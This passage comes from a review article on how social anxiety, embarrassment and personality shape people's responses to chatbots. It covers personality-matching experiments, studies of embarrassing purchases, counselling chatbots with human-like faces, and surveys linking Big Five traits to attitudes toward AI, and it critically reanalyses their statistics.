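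A similar experiment with 97 people compared extraverted and introverted versions. Extraverts felt closer to the extraverted version than introverts did, but introverts showed no special liking for the introverted one.

In their third experiment, Castiello and colleagues gave 100 people a personality questionnaire and built two versions of GPT-4.1 for each person, one with the same Big Five profile as that person and one with the opposite profile. Sixty-four of the 100 felt closer to the matching version, and the average difference was moderate to large, at 0.57 standard deviations.

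Participants may have preferred the mirroring chatbot because it was more pleasant, rather than because it was similar to them. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot that mirrors them is agreeable and its opposite is not. The mirroring chatbots wrote more positive and fewer negative messages, and the preference for them was stronger among agreeable and extraverted participants. A better control would be a chatbot that mirrored another participant, because it would usually be pleasant too.

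A larger experiment found little benefit from matching a chatbot's personality to the user's. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed a contested proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The model was either extraverted or introverted and argued either for or against the proposal. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally, but introverts rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did, the opposite of what similarity attraction predicts. The correlations between participants' extraversion and their ratings of the introverted model were 0.19 for trust, 0.24 for satisfaction and 0.26 for warmth.

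Eder and colleagues interpret this as a sign of complementarity, since introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a partner who doesn't take the lead. The evidence for complementarity is only partial, because introverts did not rate the extraverted model higher than extraverts did. Shared opinions mattered more than personality; for trust, the standardised coefficient was 0.22 for agreement and −0.07 for a matching personality. Researchers who match personalities should therefore ensure that the matched chatbot does not also agree with the user more often.

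Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, show how matching can appear to help when something else is responsible. They asked 150 Americans to plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o travel assistant. The assistant expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. For each person they calculated an alignment score from the distance between the person's traits and the assistant's:

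alignment = 1 − distance / √80

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the five traits. People's scores run from 1 to 5 and the assistant's settings were 1, 3 and 5, so the largest possible distance is √80. Someone who scores 4 on every trait has an alignment of 0.75 with both the medium and high assistants, and 0.25 with the low one.

Alignment correlated with all six ratings of the assistant, from 0.23 for how human it seemed to 0.30 for how likeable it was. But the medium assistant was both the best liked and the closest to most people, while few people resemble the low one, which was disagreeable, careless and unstable. Once Rahman and Desai controlled for which assistant people had used, alignment explained only a further 2.5 per cent of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, and no significant amount for the other ratings. Most of the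 apparent effect of matching therefore came from the assistant's own manner, though an experiment with 150 people could have missed a small benefit.

Matching an AI's personality to the user's may affect how well they work together, even if it hardly changes how much the user likes the AI. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents that were high or low on each Big Five trait. Each pair spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank, and 1,168 other people rated the results. Extraverts did 0.39 standard deviations worse with a conscientious agent, and conscientious people did 0.29 worse with an agreeable one. Similarity could explain why conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious agent, but not why people high in openness did too.

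Participants' ratings of the teamwork showed no reliable effect of any particular pairing, so people did not noticeably enjoy the pairings that worked better any more than the others. According to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), Ju and Aral co-founded a company that develops this kind of personalisation, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

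None of these experiments tested whether social anxiety changes the effect of matching, so they neither confirm nor refute Jin and Youn's second experiment. But they make it seem unlikely that people generally prefer either similar or complementary chatbots. Dregger and colleagues suggest that the preference depends on the chatbot's social role, since people may want different things from a salesperson and a friend. If so, an anxious customer might prefer a competent chatbot with an opposite personality when seeking a refund, but one with a similar personality when chatting.

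Dregger and colleagues also question whether human traits are the right basis for matching chatbots to users. In three experiments with 395 people, extraversion did not emerge as a distinct dimension of how users saw chatbots, and in one of them a standard Big Five questionnaire gave unreliable results when applied to a chatbot. If users don't perceive a chatbot's personality on the same dimensions as a person's, they may not see a chatbot with matching traits as similar to themselves.

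Talking to a chatbot can also change how users see their own personalities. In a randomised experiment by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), people who discussed personal topics with a GPT-4o chatbot came to see their own traits as more like the chatbot's. This complicates the first two experiments by Castiello and colleagues, in which participants filled in the anxiety and extraversion questionnaires after the conversations. Someone who had warmed to the anxious chatbot might have come away feeling more anxious. The mirror experiment, Eder and colleagues, and Rahman and Desai avoided this problem by measuring personality first.

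## Embarrassing purchases and the appeal of a machine-like chatbot

Someone with little social anxiety can still dread one particular conversation, such as asking a pharmacist about diarrhoea. Jin, Walker and Walker Reczek (2025), in *Avoiding embarrassment online*, studied purchases of this kind. They ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, according to Roddel (2025), in *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online*, a news report from Jin's university. Their shoppers preferred a chatbot to a person, and a machine-like chatbot to a human-like one. The second preference is the opposite of what Jin and Youn found among consumers with social phobia. (The Jin of that earlier paper is a different researcher.)

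### Two pharmacies, three agents and a skincare chat

In one experiment, 386 undergraduates imagined buying medicine for either diarrhoea or hay fever and chose between two online pharmacies, one with human agents and one with a chatbot. Jin explains in Fast Company's *Why shoppers prefer chatbots for embarrassing purchases* (2025) that only the label on the package differed. Grabmeier (2024) reports in *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person* that 81 per cent of those buying diarrhoea medicine chose the chatbot. Of those buying hay fever medicine, 91 per cent chose human agents.

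The difference between 81 and 9 per cent is large, but it does not mean that the students felt strongly. When two shops differ in only one respect, even a faint preference can decide the choice. *Conversations with Machines* (2021), a conference poster by the same three researchers, reports a much smaller difference in an earlier version of the experiment, where 57 per cent chose the chatbot for diarrhoea medicine and 26 per cent for hay fever medicine. Both samples were undergraduates and of about the same size, so details of the set-up may have a considerable effect on the result.

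Another experiment added the question of design. Jin and colleagues asked 1,501 people to imagine buying diarrhoea medicine online and showed each of them one of three agents:

- a chatbot with a speech bubble as its icon
- a chatbot with a cartoon of a person as its icon, which used emotional phrases such as "I am so excited to see you!"
- a human agent, with a photograph of a woman.

Both chatbots identified themselves as chatbots. People were most willing to deal with the plain chatbot and least willing to deal with the human. For an earlier sample of 1,316, the poster gives averages of 3.67 for the plain chatbot, 3.26 for the human-like one and 2.95 for the human, probably on a seven-point scale. Human-like design therefore removed more than half of the plain chatbot's 0.72-point lead over the human.

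In the skincare experiment, 595 people talked to the same working chatbot, but Jin and colleagues told some of them that it was a person. All the participants had strongly agreed that they wanted to make a good impression with their skin. The chatbot asked nine multiple-choice questions, which participants could skip, and later offered a free sample in return for an email address. People who believed they were talking to a chatbot answered 7.90 questions on average, compared with 7.15 for those who believed they were talking to a person, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

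The result for email addresses needs more care. Grabmeier reports that 62 per cent were likely to give an address to the chatbot and 38 per cent to the human. These look like the rates in two groups, but they almost certainly are not. To one decimal place they are 62.3 and 37.7, which add up to exactly 100. If they were rates in two groups of equal size, the chi-square statistic, which grows with the difference between groups, would be about

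595 × (0.623 − 0.377)² ≈ 36

The poster gives a chi-square of 6.13. The figures make more sense as shares of all the addresses people left, with 62 of every 100 going to the chatbot. On that reading, if the groups were equal in size, the chi-square implies that about 18 per cent of the chatbot group left an address, compared with about 11 per cent of the group with the supposed human. The difference is still statistically significant, but far smaller than the press reports suggest.

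### From less mind to less embarrassment

Jin and colleagues explain the preference for chatbots as a chain of steps:

1. The shopper attributes less of a mind to a chatbot than to a person, and in particular less capacity to feel.
2. The shopper therefore expects less judgement from it.
3. With less judgement to fear, the shopper feels less embarrassed.
4. Less embarrassment makes the shopper more willing to ask, answer or buy.

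The skincare experiment measured mind perception and embarrassment, which statistically mediated the effect on the number of questions answered. The estimate for this path was 0.051 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.087). If it is in units of questions, the path accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.75 extra questions that people answered for the chatbot, and something else must explain most of the difference. Participants may, for example, have expected a program to be more discreet with their answers.

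Research on robots gives better evidence for the step about judgement. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, asked 407 people to imagine collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy for either a sexually transmitted disease or an ear infection. In the scenario, either a human or Pepper, a robot with a head and arms, served them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how judged they felt and how likely they were to get the medicine there.

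| Medicine for | Felt judgement, human | Felt judgement, robot | Intention to buy, human | Intention to buy, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually transmitted disease | 4.10 | 2.77 | 5.15 | 5.48 |
| Ear infection | 2.10 | 2.21 | 5.94 | 5.24 |

With the embarrassing medicine, the robot made people feel much less judged but raised their intention to buy by only a third of a point. When the medicine was for an ear infection, which isn't embarrassing, the robot lowered their intention by 0.70 points. This suggests that people generally disliked dealing with the robot, which offset some of the benefit of feeling less judged. The same is probably true of chatbots, since most people prefer a human agent for ordinary purchases.

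Researchers disagree about which mental capacity makes a machine embarrassing to deal with. Jin and colleagues stress the capacity to feel, but *Service robots agency and embarrassing service encounters*, a study that combined interviews with two laboratory experiments, stresses agency, which Holthöwer and van Doorn describe as the capacity to act with intention and form opinions. The distinction matters for chatbots that run on language models, because a user may be sure that such a chatbot feels nothing and still suspect that it can form an opinion. If people fear agency, better conversation could make chatbots more embarrassing to use even if nobody believes that they have feelings.

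### How human-like design brings the embarrassment back

On this account, a face and an emotional manner suggest a mind that can judge. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking people to imagine buying personal lubricant and to rate how far an agent could feel and be conscious. People who worried more about the impression they made had more reason to want a machine, but Dolan reports that they attributed more feeling and consciousness to a human-like chatbot, even though they knew it was a chatbot.

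The experiment with three agents is weaker support than it appears. The human-like chatbot had a different picture and different language from the plain one, so the result does not show which difference put people off. Many customers with diarrhoea might find an excited chatbot tiresome, whether or not they feel judged. Since everyone imagined buying the same embarrassing medicine, the experiment also cannot show that human-like design does harm only when people are embarrassed.

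Holthöwer and van Doorn made the missing comparison, again with robots. They varied both the robot's appearance and the product, and found that people were less inclined to acquire an embarrassing product from a very human-like robot (5.15) than from a machine-like one (5.56). The human-like robot gave a stronger sense of another social being, which made people feel more judged. This indirect effect depended on the product, as predicted, but the confidence interval barely excluded zero (−0.10 to −0.001). In a further experiment with about 1,070 people, the machine-like robot scored 6.03, the human 5.75 and the human-like robot 5.58, so human-like design removed the robot's advantage over the human.

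An embarrassed person may prefer to avoid conversation altogether. *The Effect of Anticipated Embarrassment on the Preference for Using Chatbots* (Sengupta, Chatterjee and Parker, 2021) compared a chatbot named Emma with an ordinary search bar. In one experiment, 394 people imagined looking online for information about either incontinence or charities to support. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to use the tool they were offered.

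| Topic | Emma | Search bar | Search bar's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incontinence | 5.53 | 7.49 | 1.96 |
| Charities | 5.68 | 6.33 | 0.65 |

On average, people were almost as willing to ask Emma about incontinence as about charities, and embarrassment seemed mainly to make the search bar more attractive. This differs slightly from Sengupta and colleagues' conclusion that embarrassment makes people avoid chatbots. The pattern was much the same in a second experiment with 453 people. Emma also gave people in that experiment a stronger sense of someone being there, which put them off using her only when the topic was incontinence.

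A preference for a chatbot over a human therefore depends on what else is available. The students in Jin and colleagues' study had to choose between two kinds of agent, but a customer in a real online shop can often find the pills and pay without talking to any agent.

Human-like design can also backfire for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues studied nearly 35,000 chats and ran four experiments. They found that angry customers reacted worse to human-like chatbots, which raised their expectations of help and then disappointed them.

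### Taking an unlabelled agent for a human

Many shops don't say whether the agent in the chat window is a person. Jin and colleagues asked 403 people to imagine buying lubricant with help from such an agent, then guess whether it was human. Those who worried more about how they came across on sexual matters were more likely to guess that it was. Worried people may differ from others in many ways, so a second experiment varied the product instead. Among 795 women, those who imagined buying lubricant were more likely to guess that the agent was human than those who imagined buying body lotion.

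The explanation comes from error management theory, which holds that when two mistakes differ in cost, people lean towards the cheaper one. A shopper who takes a chatbot for a person has been on guard for nothing. One who takes a person for a chatbot may reveal something mortifying to a human being, which is the more expensive mistake, as uxpsychology, in *Do Users Prefer Chatbots Over Humans?*, explains. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is human, *G* the cost of being on guard for nothing and *E* the cost of being exposed to a person unawares. Caution pays when

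*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, that is, when *p* > *G* / (*G* + *E*)

If exposure is as bad as needless caution, the shopper should be on guard only when the agent is more likely than not to be human. If exposure is four times as bad, the shopper should be on guard whenever the probability that the agent is human is above one in five. A human-like picture raises *p* and an embarrassing product raises *E*, so together they make caution much more likely.

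This reasoning explains why a shopper would act as if the agent were human, but it explains less well why the shopper would believe it, since a shopper who is unsure may still be careful. Shoppers may instead expect companies to use trained staff for intimate products, which would also produce the difference between lubricant and lotion.

Customers who would be embarrassed to buy from a person get less relief from a chatbot if the shop doesn't label it as one. Walker Reczek pointed out in 2024 that most American states did not require companies to disclose their chatbots, and argued that companies may want to do so anyway. However, in a field experiment by Luo and colleagues, described by uxpsychology, undisclosed chatbots sold as well as human agents, but sales fell once customers knew they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosure seems to help when customers fear judgement, but to hurt sales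 when they mainly want good advice.

### Public self-consciousness

Embarrassing products make almost anyone self-conscious, but some people are self-conscious more of the time. A study from China, Zhou and Li's (2024) *The influence of communicating agent on users’ willingness to interact*, measured public self-consciousness in 165 people. UBC Sauder's *Self-Consciousness Revised* defines this as the tendency to think about the aspects of oneself that are on public display, such as behaviour and mannerisms. The participants then imagined planning a holiday on an app with help from either a chatbot or a human agent. The study split them into two groups at the median self-consciousness score. All averages below are on seven-point scales.

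| Public self-consciousness | Willingness, chatbot | Willingness, human | Self-presentation concern, chatbot | Self-presentation concern, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.49 | 4.55 | 4.21 | 5.36 |
| Low | 4.30 | 4.40 | 3.43 | 3.46 |

Self-conscious people were 0.94 points more willing to interact with the chatbot than with the human, while the others were almost equally willing to interact with either. Self-presentation concern followed the same pattern and statistically mediated the effect. Some of the paper's p-values don't match the test statistics beside them, but the averages and their spread support the moderation by self-consciousness.

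The study is more relevant to social anxiety than its title suggests, because six of the 13 items Zhou and Li list under public self-consciousness come from the original Self-Consciousness Scale's separate social anxiety subscale, according to the scoring instructions published by PsyToolkit. These items include shyness in new situations and nervousness when speaking to a group. Their "high" group was therefore partly a socially anxious group. Since Zhou and Li combined the items into a single score, the published results don't show whether anxiety or self-consciousness made the difference.

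A third experiment by Zhou and Li, with 306 people and a short scripted chat, tested embarrassing products again. For a drug to increase libido, willingness was 5.30 with the chatbot and 4.08 with the human agent. For a cold remedy, the difference was not significant (4.69 against 4.88). The researchers think that *mianzi*, the Chinese concept of social standing in others' eyes, may make people especially careful about the impression they give, and they recommend repeating the work in more individualist countries. The American experiments found a similar effect for embarrassing products but did not test the holiday scenario.

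### Can embarrassment stand in for social anxiety?

A socially anxious person buying hay fever pills may behave roughly like an ordinary person buying diarrhoea pills. Both would expect a human agent to think badly of them, and a chatbot should relieve both. The holiday experiment fits this idea, because self-conscious people preferred the chatbot even though they had nothing embarrassing to buy. The robot experiment by Nomura and colleagues also fits, because anxious students felt calmer before meeting a machine.

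The parallel is weaker for the design of the chatbot. An embarrassed shopper wants to get the pills and leave, but socially anxious people often want company as well. In the invented example used earlier to explain Jin and Youn's result, the gain from human-like design comes to

2*c* − *f*

where *c* is the value placed on company and *f* the fear of rejection. The fearful customer who was short of company gained 2.5. A shopper with the same fear (*f* = 1.5) but little wish for company (*c* = 0.2) would lose 1.1, and so would want the opposite chatbot. Jin and Youn's finding and that of Jin and colleagues could therefore both be right. No experiment has yet tested this by measuring social anxiety and loneliness in people who buy both embarrassing and ordinary products.

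The effect of embarrassment may also depend on lasting traits. In a small experiment by Sengupta and colleagues, 89 people imagined having involuntary flatulence and looking for advice on a medical website. Those who expected to be more embarrassed were less willing to ask Emma, but only if they had low self-esteem. This difference by self-esteem fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and low self-esteem is not the same as social anxiety, though both make people more likely to expect others to think badly of them. If the pattern holds, embarrassing purchases would affect anxious people more than the average shopper, and experiments on unselected volunteers would underestimate how much anxious people want to avoid a human-like agent.

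### Imagined purchases and real behaviour

Most of these results come from people who imagined a purchase and rated what they would do. Someone who imagines buying diarrhoea pills from a human agent may focus on an embarrassment that, in a real illness, would matter less than getting the pills quickly. The results could also understate embarrassment, since people who are calm about an imagined conversation may lose their nerve in a real one.

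Holthöwer and van Doorn tested real choices in a laboratory. Ninety-eight students had to collect a free sample from one of two rooms, one with a robot and one with a human assistant, and say aloud which product they had come for. Some collected the product they had ranked as most embarrassing out of haemorrhoid cream, a sex toy and a chlamydia test. The others collected something unembarrassing, such as hand cream. Of the students with an embarrassing product, 75 per cent chose the robot, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. This difference of 43 percentage points lies between the 72 and 31 points in the two versions of the imagined pharmacy. It suggests that the imagined choices were broadly realistic, although the students may have had an extra reason to avoid the human assistant, since they might see that person again in a lecture.

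Outside the laboratory the effects look smaller. The same researchers showed 11,815 Facebook users one of four advertisements for an online chat about body fat. When the advertisement mentioned overweight and obesity, 1.26 per cent clicked if it featured a robot adviser and 0.74 per cent if it featured a human. When it mentioned fitness, the rates were 0.93 and 0.73 per cent, which did not differ significantly. If Facebook showed the four versions about equally often, each received only a few dozen clicks, too few to establish that the robot's advantage was larger for the embarrassing topic. People may also have clicked as much from curiosity about a robot as from relief at avoiding a human.

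None of these experiments measured real purchases that customers made with their own money. Jin also names less obvious situations that still need testing, such as women asking for a car repair quote and men shopping for cosmetics, where customers may worry more about being stereotyped than about the product itself.

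## Counselling chatbots with human faces and a warm style

A counselling client has to talk about personal matters, often at length, whereas someone buying diarrhoea tablets can keep the conversation short. A socially anxious client may badly want a sympathetic listener but dread what the listener will think. A human face and a warm manner could make a counselling chatbot seem more sympathetic, more judgemental or both.

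### Human faces, robot faces and no face

In *Do Anthropomorphic Chatbots Increase Counseling Satisfaction and Reuse Intention?* (2023), Park, Lee and Chung asked 374 US adults to simulate a counselling session with a chatbot that had a human face or a robot face. They built both versions with Dialogflow, a Google tool that matches what a user writes to topics the designer has prepared. The human face led to higher satisfaction with the counselling and a stronger intention to use the chatbot again. Social rapport, the sense of getting on well with the counsellor, statistically mediated the effect.

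Social anxiety moderated the effect of the face on both outcomes, but the abstract does not give the direction, so this result is no evidence that anxious people in particular want a counsellor with a human face. Suppose that the human face raised satisfaction by 0.4 points on average, in a sample with equal numbers of more and less anxious people. That average could come from a gain of 0.7 among the more anxious half and 0.1 among the rest, which would agree with what Jin and Youn found in customer service. It could also come from a loss of 0.1 among the more anxious half, who would then have slightly preferred the robot, and a gain of 0.9 among the rest.

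The participants were also recruited online and acted out a session, and most were probably not looking for help. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* summarises a result of this kind as increased "patient satisfaction", which makes it sound more clinical than it was.

*Counseling Chatbot Design* (2024), a study from Yonsei University in South Korea, found that a visual cue in a chatbot's interface reduced how much participants disclosed and how much companionship they felt. The chatbot conducted an intake interview, the first meeting in which a counsellor asks about a client's problems and background. The researchers also varied the chatbot's gender and personality, but neither had an effect on its own. The abstract does not mention social anxiety.

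The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Park, Lee and Chung compared two kinds of face, while the Yonsei researchers seem to have compared having a visual cue with having none. People might disclose most to a text-only chatbot and still prefer a human face to a robot's when there is a face. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a client can be satisfied with a session in which they revealed very little.

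The effect of a face may depend on how the chatbot talks. *Counseling Chatbot Design* found that the chatbot's characteristics also had combined effects, although the abstract does not describe them. For example, a reserved counsellor with a visible face may seem to be watching and forming an opinion of the user, like the human counsellors in Nomura and colleagues' experiment, who did little but nod. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* cites evidence that chatbots with both visual and verbal human cues can encourage disclosure.

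In the pilot study *A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management*, participants used a chatbot for health anxiety (persistent worry about illness) that appeared as a robot figure. They unexpectedly preferred this to a human figure, which they associated with mistrust and with the worries about judgement they would have with a real person. However, they were only imagining the human version, and health anxiety is a different condition from social anxiety.

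### Combining a warm style with a human-like appearance

*The roles of verbal socialness and visual anthropomorphism*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, reports two online experiments on how a chatbot's style and appearance relate to social anxiety. The abstract gives the design and the direction of most results, but no sample sizes, questionnaires or coefficients, so readers can't judge from it how large the effects were.

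In Study 1, a chatbot asked participants about their current mood and suggested ways to look after themselves. It had either a warm, "social-oriented" style or a task-oriented one, and looked either more or less human. The researcher also compared people with low and high social anxiety, which made eight groups in all. The main measures were:

- mind perception
- perceived intimacy, or how close participants felt to the chatbot
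- fear of negative evaluation
- information overload, the feeling of having too much to take in
- felt support
- willingness to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

Style, appearance and social anxiety had a three-way interaction on mind perception. An example with invented ratings from 1 to 7 shows what this means:

| Invented data | Task-oriented, less human-like | Task-oriented, more human-like | Warm, less human-like | Warm, more human-like |
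|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-anxiety users | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| High-anxiety users | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

For low-anxiety users, the warm style adds 0.4 points whatever the chatbot looks like. For high-anxiety users, it adds 0.3 points with the less human-like chatbot and 1.2 with the more human-like one, so a more human-like appearance increases the effect of style by 0.9 points. The three-way interaction is the difference between this increase and the low-anxiety group's increase of 0, or 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

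In Study 1, the effect of the chatbot's style depended on its appearance among more anxious participants but not among less anxious ones. The researcher tested the three-way interaction between style, appearance and anxiety, so this is better evidence of a difference between the groups than Kang and Gratch's separate regressions on shyness and disclosure.

Study 2 varied only the chatbot's style and appearance, and all its participants had relatively high social anxiety. This time the chatbot taught them about social anxiety and how to cope with it. The warm style led them to see more of a mind in the chatbot, and a human-like appearance strengthened this effect, as in the invented table.

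Loneliness, which the three-condition theory links to anthropomorphism, might explain why anxious users respond to the combination of a human face and a warm style. A face or a few kind words alone may be too weak a sign of a mind, while the two together may be a stronger one. The abstract does not mention loneliness, so this is a guess.

### How the same perception can bring closeness and fear

The researcher then used structural equation modelling, which estimates several regression equations together, to relate mind perception to the other measures. People who saw more of a mind in the chatbot felt closer to it. They also feared its judgement more and felt more overloaded with information. The abstract reports these links:

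| Link | Study 1 | Study 2 | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and appearance jointly affect mind perception | Yes, in the more anxious group | Yes | Experimental |
| More perceived mind, more intimacy | Yes | Yes | Correlational |
| More perceived mind, more fear of negative evaluation | Yes | Yes | Correlational |
| More perceived mind, more information overload | Yes | Yes | Correlational |
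| More intimacy, more felt support and willingness to follow advice | Yes | Yes | Correlational |
| More fear, less felt support | Yes | Not reported | Correlational |
| More overload, less willingness to follow advice | Yes | Yes | Correlational |
| More overload, less felt support | Not reported | Yes | Correlational |

If these links are causal, human-like design helps and harms the same user at once. Suppose that a warm chatbot with a human face raises mind perception by one point. This raises intimacy by 0.5 points, and each point of intimacy adds 0.6 points of felt support. It also raises fear by 0.2 points, and each point of fear removes 0.5 points of support. Leaving overload aside, the change in support is

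0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20

Now suppose that another user has something shameful to admit, so that fear rises by 0.8 points instead:

0.5 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10

The human-like design increases support for the first user and reduces it for the second, although it makes the chatbot seem to have more of a mind by the same amount for both, and both feel equally close to it. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of user, average support would change by only 0.05 points, so a researcher who compared averages could easily conclude that the design made no difference.

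This could reconcile several of the conflicting findings. Jin and Youn's socially phobic consumers probably had little to confess to a shop's chatbot, so they could enjoy its company at little risk. Embarrassed shoppers, however, had good reason to fear its judgement. In Park, Lee and Chung's simulated counselling, participants could decide how much to reveal about themselves, so a human face could improve rapport without making most people feel exposed.

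The Yonsei study fits this account less well. Fear of judgement would explain why the picture reduced disclosure. But if the account is right, the picture should also have made the chatbot better company, and companionship fell too. The picture may have raised expectations that the conversation did not meet, or it may have been unappealing or failed to suggest a mind.

The thesis abstract does not report whether people felt more supported overall by the warm, human-like chatbot than by the plain one. A clinic choosing between the two would need that result more than the separate links. Neither study compared the chatbots with a human counsellor, so even the most frightening version may have been less frightening than a person. Feeling supported and being willing to follow advice also do not show that social anxiety itself decreased.

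### Correlation and cause

The experiments establish that the chatbot's design affected how much of a mind anxious users saw in it. The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker, because the researcher did not manipulate mind perception separately from the design. For example, a warm chatbot might make people feel close to it simply by being kind, and separately lead them to see more of a mind in it.

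People who attributed more of a mind to the chatbot felt more intimacy with it, but also felt more judged. A general liking for the chatbot could explain the intimacy, but not the feeling of being judged. Social anxiety might explain that feeling, because more anxious people may be quicker both to attribute a mind to a chatbot and to fear judgement from any listener. Study 2 reduces this problem by including only relatively anxious people, but they would still have differed in how anxious they were.

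A client's fear of being judged could also come first, and lead them to see the chatbot as something that can judge them. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, shoppers who worried more about the impression they made were more likely to take an unlabelled agent for a human.

Researchers could test the link directly by giving everyone the same chatbot and changing only what people believe about its mind. Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments with a supposed hotline worker came close to this, and they support the idea that people hold back when they believe the listener has a mind. But a supposed hotline worker is a stronger manipulation than a cartoon face, because a real person can also remember, gossip or disapprove.

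The abstract reports the link between fear and support for Study 1 but not for Study 2, where every participant was relatively anxious. These participants may have been too alike in their fear for a correlation to show up. But if fear did not reduce support among them, the account would fail for the people it is mainly meant to explain.

Information overload has received less attention than fear, but both studies link it to less willingness to follow advice. According to cognitive models of social anxiety, anxious people in company tend to monitor how they are coming across, which leaves them less attention for what the other person is telling them. If they treat a chatbot as another person, they may do the same and take in less of its advice. A warm chatbot's greetings, compliments and expressions of concern may also add to the overload simply by giving people more to read.

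How researchers measure mind perception also matters. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, compared a relational chatbot style with a "transparent" one that stresses that the chatbot is a machine. Its measure of human-likeness averaged five ratings, including "machine-like" to "human-like", "not aware" to "aware" and "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly". A chatbot that wrote well would score higher on this scale even with users who were sure it had no awareness. To separate closeness from fear, researchers would need to find out whether users thought the chatbot cared about them, had an opinion of them or just wrote well.

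### Surveys of students and companion users

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* that chatbots that are too human-like could trigger anxious users' fear of social contact, but they say that empirical research has not tested this idea. The Hong Kong experiments offer at least indirect evidence for it. Li and colleagues' own survey of 501 students in southwest China measured trust in chatbots, not fear.

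More socially anxious students attributed slightly more human qualities to chatbots (correlation 0.23) and trusted them slightly more (0.22). Among students who attributed unusually few human qualities to chatbots (one standard deviation below the mean), those who scored 10 points higher on social anxiety rated chatbots' intelligence an average of 2.6 points higher on a 24-item scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Social anxiety had no significant relation to perceived intelligence among students at the mean or one standard deviation above it.

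Li and colleagues recommend that designers avoid excessive human-like traits. Their data give little support for this advice, because students who attributed more human qualities to chatbots also tended to trust them more (correlation 0.79). However, perceived intelligence, trust and human qualities all correlated with one another at between 0.76 and 0.80, so the three scales may largely reflect how favourably students viewed chatbots overall.

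In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), users who found their companion chatbot more human-like thought it did more for their social health. Perceived human-likeness accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in this benefit, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.51. Users who attributed more consciousness, feeling or agency to the chatbot also reported more benefit. This fits the link between perceived mind and intimacy, but a sample of current users is poorly suited to detecting fear, because people who felt judged by a human-like companion would probably have stopped using it.

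## Personality traits and the acceptance of chatbots

Few large surveys of chatbot users measure social anxiety. Many measure the Big Five instead, but their findings about introverts or neurotic people may not apply to socially anxious people.

The Big Five model places everyone somewhere on each of five scales. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, describe the traits roughly like this:

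- Openness is intellectual curiosity, imagination and a feeling for art.
- Conscientiousness is being organised, productive and responsible.
- Extraversion is sociability, assertiveness and energy.
- Agreeableness is compassion, respect for others and a readiness to trust them.
- Neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety, low mood and emotional ups and downs.

The surveys measure four different outcomes. An attitude to AI is an opinion about the whole technology, including surveillance and self-driving cars as well as chatbots. An intention is a plan to use a chatbot or follow its recommendations. Frequency of use is how often people say they use a chatbot, and dependence is how far they rely on it to get things done. *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025) surveyed 3,689 Japanese adults in March 2025 and found a correlation of only 0.31 between a positive attitude to AI and weekly use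 of generative AI, so a trait that predicts one can have little to do with the other.

### Attitudes to AI in general

In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) gave 298 American adults a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 12 statements about AI, half favourable and half unfavourable. They then entered all five traits into one regression, along with age and gender. Agreeableness was the only trait that significantly predicted attitudes, with a standardised coefficient of 0.29. A person one standard deviation more agreeable than another, but otherwise alike, had on average an attitude 0.29 standard deviations more positive. The coefficients for the other traits were 0.09 for openness, 0.08 for neuroticism, 0.01 for extraversion and −0.01 for conscientiousness. Together, the five traits explained a further 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes beyond age and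 gender.

Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people trust the companies behind AI more readily. Consistent with this, people inclined to believe in conspiracies had more negative attitudes toward AI (−0.22).

The table compares the simple correlations from this study with those from Japan and from *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a study of 253 Chinese medical students.

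| Correlation with positive attitude to AI | United States (298 adults) | Japan (3,689 adults) | China (253 medical students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.04 |

Agreeableness correlates with attitude at about 0.20 in all three samples. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so agreeableness accounts for about 4 per cent (0.20²) of the differences in attitude.

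Another way to picture the size is to divide people at the median of both agreeableness and attitude. If the two were unrelated, 50 of every 100 people in the more agreeable half would have an above-median attitude. A common rule of thumb adds half the correlation:

0.50 + 0.20 / 2 = 0.60

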